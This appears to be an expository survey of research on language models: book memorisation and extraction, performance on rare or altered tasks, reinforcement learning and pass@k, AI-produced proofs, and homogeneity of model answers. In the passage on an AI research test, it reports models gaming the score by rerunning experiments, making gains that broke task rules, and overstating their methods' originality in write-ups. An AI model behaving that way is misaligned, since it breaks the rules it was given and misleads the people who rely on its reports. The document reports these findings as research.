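The probability that a model generates a given 50-token suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token become large ones. If each token has a probability of 98%, the suffix has a probability of 36%, or about one in three attempts. At 90% per token it is about 0.5%, or one in 200, and at 50% it is less than one in a quadrillion. One of Meta's first Llama models assigns a probability of 35% to a 50-token suffix from *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

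### Books in open-weight models

Researchers ran the test on 14 models with public weights, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing. Meta's Llama models and EleutherAI's Pythia had Books3 in their training data.

Extraction rates were low on randomly chosen passages from thousands of these books. The highest was about 0.6%, for Llama 3.1 70B. This average could come from a little memorisation everywhere or a lot in a few places, so the researchers also tested each of the 200 books from beginning to end, moving forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* alone yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The table shows the percentage of a book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

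| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3 | 34.8 | 58.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2 | 67.3 | 30.6 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| *Beloved* | 12.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For most of the 200 books, the researchers extracted little from any model apart from the copyright notice. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, is typical. Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most, but less than 2% of the text was extractable from it for 126 of the books, more than 10% for 41 and more than half for 15. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, including many classics and bestsellers, so memorisation is probably rarer in Books3 as a whole.

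Models tend to reproduce more of a famous book, presumably because other websites repeat its text, but sales alone do not explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only 2.7% of *Fifty Shades of Grey* and 1.2% of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. Models also do not necessarily reproduce the books they were trained on. Pythia was trained on the same collection but reproduced almost nothing from it, and Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B, reproduced about a third as much of *Harry Potter*.

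These percentages depend on the threshold and the length of the prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 50% reduces the extractable share of *Harry Potter* from 96% to 43%. When the prompt contains 800 tokens of the book instead of 50, the share of *Beloved* extractable from Llama 3.1 70B rises from 12.5% to nearly 80%. A low score with short prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a book.

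Each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so a high score does not mean that the whole book can be extracted in one piece. The researchers did manage this for *Harry Potter*, using Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search with eight candidates. They intervened only to insert a heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also obtained long near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models, but they got far less for most of the books they tried.

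A successful extraction, like a match found by searching, does not show which copy the model learned from. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the test found four memorised passages in *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 could have learned from many other sources.

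### What a completed passage proves

A model's completion of a passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model could not have completed the passage without training on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that each could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word.

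Many of these passages survived in the data as near-copies, or as shorter fragments that the filter had missed. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen that particular text. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning a model on specially built texts. The model learned to complete the target passage even though none of the texts shared a run of the chosen length with it.

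A model can learn a passage from near-copies of it, which makes it hard to show that a particular document was in the training data. This is less of a problem for the claim that the model memorised the passage, because a model that learned it from near-copies has still memorised it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more broadly that the right prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model that has learned to add can answer a sum it never saw. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text and found that the share of training passages the models could complete fell as the training set grew. Eventually it almost equalled the share for unseen passages, so nearly all the remaining "extraction" was good prediction. However, their result applies to text that occurs once in the data, which excludes famous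 books that are quoted and copied all over the web.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues accept that generating a training text does not by itself prove that the model memorised it. A model asked to repeat a passage in its prompt does equally well on training text and new text. Less obvious methods can fail in the same way. One searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given quotation. It worked equally well on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

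They address this by using unseen text to set the threshold. They score passages that match the training passages in source, format and length but appeared too late to be in the data, then choose an acceptable false-positive rate. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest of their scores. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher. This also handles prompts that ask the model to repeat a passage, because unseen text scores just as high on them and so no training passage counts as memorised.

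For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the threshold was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes, many of which are easy to predict, and about 0.000009 for 50-token suffixes. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1% subtracted, 2.6% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.1% of the ten-token suffixes counted as memorised, although the model reproduces ten-token suffixes far more often.

For books, the researchers paired each training book with a later one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", and used its highest remaining score as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A 50-token suffix scores $10^{-21}$ if the model gives each correct token an average probability of 38%, and no passage of the new books' own prose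 scored higher.

The lower thresholds reveal much more memorisation than the earlier cut-off of 0.1%:

| Share of the book (Llama 3.1 70B) | Cut-off of 0.1% | Threshold from unseen book | 100,000 times that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.3% | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, a single suffix passed.

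One newer book is a weak baseline, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim a false-positive rate for this version of the test. Matching the books by author also doesn't control for how much they are discussed online. People have discussed the plot and characters of *The Da Vinci Code* there for years, which could make its sentences somewhat easier to predict even for a model that had never seen them. This would matter most for passages just above the threshold. Most of the passages still pass when the threshold is 100,000 times higher (last column), which suggests that online discussion does not explain much of the result.

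Much of this memorised text could not be obtained in practice. If a model produces a suffix with probability $p$, the probability of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of success takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it passes the memorisation test and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorised.

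The gap between those two figures may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, agree that extraction shows that the weights encode a text in some form, but courts have not settled whether this makes the model a copy in the legal sense. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, but an English court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy only where extraction is straightforward. On that view, the 12.3% would matter more than the 68.5%. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases.

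### How much a model can hold

Extraction tests one text at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues estimated the total amount of information a model can hold about its training data. Their method uses the fact that a model can compress a text it predicts well. Storing a text takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so a text that the model predicts better takes fewer bits.

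Some of that saving comes from knowing the language in general. To separate it out, they compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge, and count only the extra saving as memorisation:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \log_2 p_\theta(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a passage takes 704 bits to encode with no knowledge of language, 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under test. The model under test has then memorised 50 bits about the passage, and the other 504 bits it saves come from generalisation. For real text, the reference is a model trained on a much larger collection that includes the same passages. The reference model may have memorised a little of them too, in which case the measure underestimates memorisation.

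Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training models on random strings. These strings have no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

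On real text, models also memorised until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better, perhaps because they no longer had room to store passages separately and had to rely on what the passages had in common.

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the smallest Llama 3 model, the estimate gives

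$$8\times10^{9} \times 3.6 \approx 2.9\times10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 3.6\ \text{GB}, \qquad \frac{2.9\times10^{10}}{1.5\times10^{13}} \approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token.}$$

Storing ordinary text word for word might plausibly take about three bits per token beyond general knowledge. At that rate, the model's whole capacity would hold about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the training data. A book of 100,000 tokens would need only about 38 kilobytes, so hundreds of books would fit into less than 1% of the capacity. A model can therefore memorise whole novels while storing almost nothing about the average page of its training data.

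The same limit affects attempts to find out whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest method is to check whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. Morris and colleagues predict from their measurements that, for an average text, this method works no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The model in the example trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

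The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the same approach to small two-layer models and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Its models had to learn one random label for each four-token input, while Morris and colleagues' models had to predict every token of a longer string. At the lower rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 0.8 GB, or 0.0004 bits per training token.

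Neither team measured models anywhere near that size, and both figures could be too low, because training does not always find the most efficient way to store information. But developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if all those bits went to memorising text, the model would have less than 0.01 bits per token of training data.

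## Testing whether a model can go beyond what is common in its data

A model can store only a tiny fraction of its training text, so it has to generalise most of the time. It may still generalise narrowly, succeeding mainly on problems that resemble common ones. To test for this, researchers take a task with a fixed rule, such as decoding a cipher or adding two numbers, and compare the model's accuracy on cases that are common in text with its accuracy on cases that are rare but no more complicated. Someone who knew the rule would do about equally well on both. If the model does worse on the rare cases, it is probably relying partly on familiarity.

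### Likely and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is just as simple but about 60 times rarer, and both models were much worse at decoding it.

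The researchers also varied the sentence the model had to produce. They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
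|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer}) \, P(\text{answer})$$

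Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some probability to wrong answers, so its output also depends on how common each sentence is. Suppose the message fits the right answer nine times as well as it fits a misreading. The right answer gets 90% of the probability if the two sentences are equally common, but only about 8% if the misreading is 100 times as common.

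GPT-4 sometimes decoded a message into a fluent but wrong sentence. For one message, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so the fact that models read tokens instead of letters does not seem to explain the errors. The main experiments did not ask the models to work step by step, which often improves accuracy. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that rare cases are harder for the models, not impossible.

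### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They asked four models to add in base 9, to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model might fail because it missed the changed rule, so each task came with an easy check that it had understood the rule. For base 9, the models had to say which number comes after a given one.

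The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the normal ones, even where they passed the check. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues point out that altered tasks may be harder in themselves, which would make models seem more dependent on common patterns than they are. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Models could also seem less dependent than they are if the altered versions are common in the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they occur. Models that did well on the normal tasks mostly did well on the altered ones too, so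 some of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

OpenAI used extra reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their earlier study with o1. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

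Rare versions of a task hardly lowered o1's accuracy. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms. On a harder sorting task, in which every word started with the letter *i*, o1 did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. Reasoning at length seems to make up for much of the unfamiliarity, but it requires more computation.

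Later studies have mostly altered famous puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used 30 riddles, such as the one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, where they usually went wrong by inventing a trick. A group of 100 people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

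To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

The comparison with people is fair only for the altered riddles, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off and had to explain each answer in one sentence, so they could not use the longer reasoning that had helped o1. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally.

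*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of error on 149 variations of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations, often giving the solution to the original. The failure rate in such studies depends on how the puzzles are chosen. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles until the solution was trivial. Their instructions were to check that large models still got the edited puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. A collection made this way shows that such failures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

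Another weakness is that rewriting a text can change its difficulty as well as its familiarity. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for this and keeps the task fixed while varying only how familiar the entities are. Models still did worse when the entities were fictitious.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested a much larger change. Five models were given 80 programming problems to solve in languages invented as jokes or puzzles, along with each language's documentation. Whitespace, for example, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The table shows the best result any model achieved with any of five prompting methods, some of which let the model see error messages and try again.

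| Language | Public repositories with its tag on GitHub | Best share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to a lack of training data, but their figures only partly support this. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace or Brainfuck but the best result. The inventors of these languages also deliberately made them hard to write, so an experienced programmer with the same documentation would struggle too. The study has no human comparison to show how much a programmer would struggle.

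Sharma, Thorat and Chopra's sequel, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files and run their code. The strongest agents often wrote and debugged Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing that code directly. A model can thus get around a gap in its training data by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A test that allows only a single answer would not reveal this ability.

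### The "stochastic parrot" argument

Critics often cite such failures to support a well-known argument from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), that a language model stitches words together according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues argue that people who talk to each other build up a shared picture of the world and of what each of them means, while a model gets only words and their order. In their view, readers supply the meaning of a model's text themselves, as they would with a human author. The paper is mainly about the costs and risks of ever larger models, and it recommends choosing and documenting training data carefully rather than taking in everything on the web.

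The usual reply is that predicting text well can require learning about whatever produced it. The record of a chess game lists only the moves, but the position determines which moves are legal. A model that keeps track of the board will therefore predict the next move better than one that has learned only which moves tend to follow each other. Similarly, learning to add takes less room than storing all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers.

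Wu and colleagues cite several studies that found meaningful representations of the world in models trained only on text. In one, researchers could use a few examples to match the models' representations of north, south, east and west to an actual space. Wu and colleagues' own tests suggest that models apply this knowledge less flexibly than people would expect. Most models were worse at locating objects when the researchers rotated or rearranged the compass directions. Of these changes, they usually did best with swapping north and south, perhaps because some drawing libraries put the vertical axis upside down.

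The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system trained only on form has no access to meaning. Accuracy tests cannot settle this, because someone who holds this view can accept that a system without understanding gives correct answers. The second is that the output is a recombination of observed sequences, which accuracy tests can help assess. Models do better than chance on many altered tasks, so they must do more than recombine observed sequences. They still do much better on the common versions, so they have not fully learned the general rules.

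### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whether or not they are common in the training data, so it could take a model beyond imitation. But the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it, so training might only make the base model's better answers more frequent.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. As with extraction, even a small chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems:

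| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it with 256 attempts because training has removed the answers that solved problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) report this pattern for several model families, model sizes and training algorithms. They conclude that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

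A high pass@k can also come from luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, 256 random guesses have about a 92% chance of including it. Some of the base models' successes that appear only after many attempts could therefore be lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, at least on problems where a program checks only the final answer.

It is also debatable whether a model already has an ability if it produces the solution with only a tiny probability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will complete the proof in about 37% of attempts. Training has only shifted probability towards better steps, each of which the base model could already produce, but in practice the model has gained a new ability.

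*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard reinforcement learning tends to keep a model within the base model's range. When every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems at the edge of its ability. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take the model beyond that range. The test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails when both get the same large number of attempts. On this view, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from one way of training, not from reinforcement learning in general.

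### New mathematics

Solutions to open problems are a more direct test, because the training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has written. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and described it as innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The model combined existing ideas, but in a way that specialists had not managed in 80 years. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

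In October, OpenAI released 372 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists take this to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. The proof has been confirmed correct by a version written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

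*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years. Such proofs often depend on a code, a way of encoding information with redundancy. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and that this code was neither of two familiar to specialists. She was much less impressed by the writing, which she called horrible, with citations that were often irrelevant and confusing.

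This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only rearrange existing solutions, because an expert who knew the standard constructions didn't recognise this one. But she commented on the day of the release, when almost nobody had understood the proofs, and mathematicians may still trace parts of the construction to earlier work. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new. Human researchers were also making progress on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

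In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to make fun of the argument that language models only recombine patterns from their training data. He also noted that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had.

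These proofs show what the systems can do at their best, but not how often they succeed, because the released results leave out failed attempts, much as the edited puzzles left out those that models got right. The proofs also come from models that were trained extensively after the next-token stage, so they don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

### Rediscovering a training method

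Results in AI research have been less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new post-training method. Their methods were compared with a recent one developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

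GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the model's method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both write-ups overstated the methods' originality.

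Other results from the same test make it less clear that this is the limit of imitation the parrot argument would predict. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of it. Another newer model, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. If models struggle even when they know the answer, a poor score does not show that they lack original ideas, because they may have failed at carrying out the research. The test also covers only one human invention so far.

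The difference from mathematics may have more to do with feedback than with originality. A model can check a formal proof exactly and as often as it likes, while training experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. Results on a smaller training task fit this explanation. In July 2026, the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compared models' attempts to speed up the training of a small image classifier. These experiments need so little compute that each solution can be measured over 200 runs. Fable introduced new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the existing method, for instance by shortening the training schedule.

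## Measuring how alike the answers of one model, and of different models, are

A model that can write something new may still give nearly the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. To detect this, researchers collect many answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ. Very similar answers from one model are a sign of mode collapse. Researchers also compare answers from different models, since switching between models adds little variety if their answers are similar.

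### Collecting the answers

Several later studies copy the procedure that Jiang, Chai and colleagues used in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They gave each model 100 requests and sampled 50 answers to each request, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p means the model picks each token from only the most likely ones, which together have 90% of the probability.

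Every model has to run with the same sampling settings, because a lower temperature or top-p makes any model's answers more alike. Even a top-p of 0.9 removes some variety. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, set top-p to 1 so that sampling would not distort the models' probabilities.

Faulty answers can make a model's output look more varied than it is. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, tested 23 models in 13 languages. The smallest Gemma models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing incoherent strings of characters. To avoid this problem, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, discarded irrelevant and incomplete answers and kept only the prompts for which every model had at least 30 usable answers.

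### Measures of wording, meaning and ideas

The simplest measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. A low score means the answers reuse the same phrases. But larger sets repeat more phrases, so 50 answers from a model would score lower than three answers from people even if both sets were equally varied.

Self-BLEU avoids this problem by comparing two answers at a time and averaging over the pairs. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of one text's n-grams also occur in another. A Self-BLEU of 1 means all the answers are identical.

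Both measures depend only on wording. "Time is a river" shares two of its three word pairs with "Time is a thief", which expresses a different idea, and none with "Hours flow past like a stream", which expresses much the same idea.

Mean embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, the average over all pairs of $n$ answers is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)$$

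Fifty answers give 1,225 pairs. The average similarity across these pairs does not show how the answers are grouped, since one large group with a few outliers can have the same average as several smaller groups.

The Vendi score converts the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. The similarities go into a table with a row and a column for each answer. Dividing the table by $n$ and calculating its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, gives

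$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Fifty identical answers have a Vendi score of 1, and fifty answers with no similarity have a score of 50. The score's accuracy depends on the similarity measure used. If every pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.7, as answers to the same prompt often do, the score would be only about 5.8, even if all fifty answers expressed different ideas.

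Researchers can also count ideas directly. A person or a language model sorts the answers by main idea, and the exponential of the entropy of the shares gives the effective number of ideas. For shares of 80, 10 and 10%, the calculation is

$$\exp\big(-(0.8\log 0.8 + 0.1\log 0.1 + 0.1\log 0.1)\big) = \exp(0.639) \approx 1.9$$

The three ideas therefore provide about as much variety as 1.9 equally common ideas. This number depends on how the answers are sorted into ideas, for example on whether a river and a stream count as one idea or two.

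Qiu and colleagues checked 25 automatic measures against people's judgments of 90 pairs of answers. The correlation with how similar people found the meaning was 0.42 for embedding similarity, 0.61 for comparing the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model, and 0.54 for BLEU. With only 90 pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to how similar people found the form of the answers, such as their length and use of lists. People rated one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 as 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

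### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's 50 answers to the prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

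In the paper's best-known example, 25 models answered a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of their answers appeared to show just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined these clusters. The plot reduced each embedding to two dimensions. When they repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods that used the full embeddings found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, rather than two. These numbers vary too much between methods for any of them to be a reliable count of ideas.

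The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 read 750 of the new answers about time and label what each compared time to. An answer could have several labels, because 132 offered more than one metaphor.

| Metaphor for time | Share of the 750 answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when all metaphors were included. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.9, and the river's share rose to 85%. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from answers that offered users a list of options.

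Of the 2,150 answers Jiang and colleagues shared from their own experiment, 90.2% mentioned the river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The original description was therefore wrong about the second cluster, but the answers were more concentrated on one idea than if they had split evenly between two.

Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so that example makes the answers look more alike than they typically were. Across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

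Passing the 0.8 threshold is weak evidence that two answers share ideas, because many pairs of answers to the same prompt pass it even when their ideas differ. The pairs in the original study passed it more often, which is still some evidence that those answers were alike.

Another of the original results needs a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a prompt, took the 50 most similar ones, and found that they came from about eight models on average. The 50 would come from one model if the models' answers did not overlap at all, and from about 22 if the answers were completely mixed. The figure of eight is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for 25 different people.

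People have also compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. A model that learned the frequencies in human writing would use that metaphor often, so frequent use alone does not show that models use it more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots and left them out.

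Jiang and colleagues also concluded that a more general remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, because rewording the prompts alone raised the measured diversity.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on three standard creativity tests. In one, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they start from a given word and write the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The participants were 102 people recruited online and seven models, each from a different developer.

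The models' answers were about as original as people's when scored one at a time, but they resembled one another much more than people's answers did. For unusual uses, the average embedding similarity was 0.54 between two models and 0.26 between two people. Similar phrasing does not explain the whole gap, because there was still a gap among one-word answers (0.29 between models and 0.15 between people).

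Some of the people could have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett checked their results against answers from in-person tests held in about 2022 or earlier. The earlier participants gave even more varied uses for objects, but less varied answers on the other two tests. The study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), covers models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now well behind the best available.

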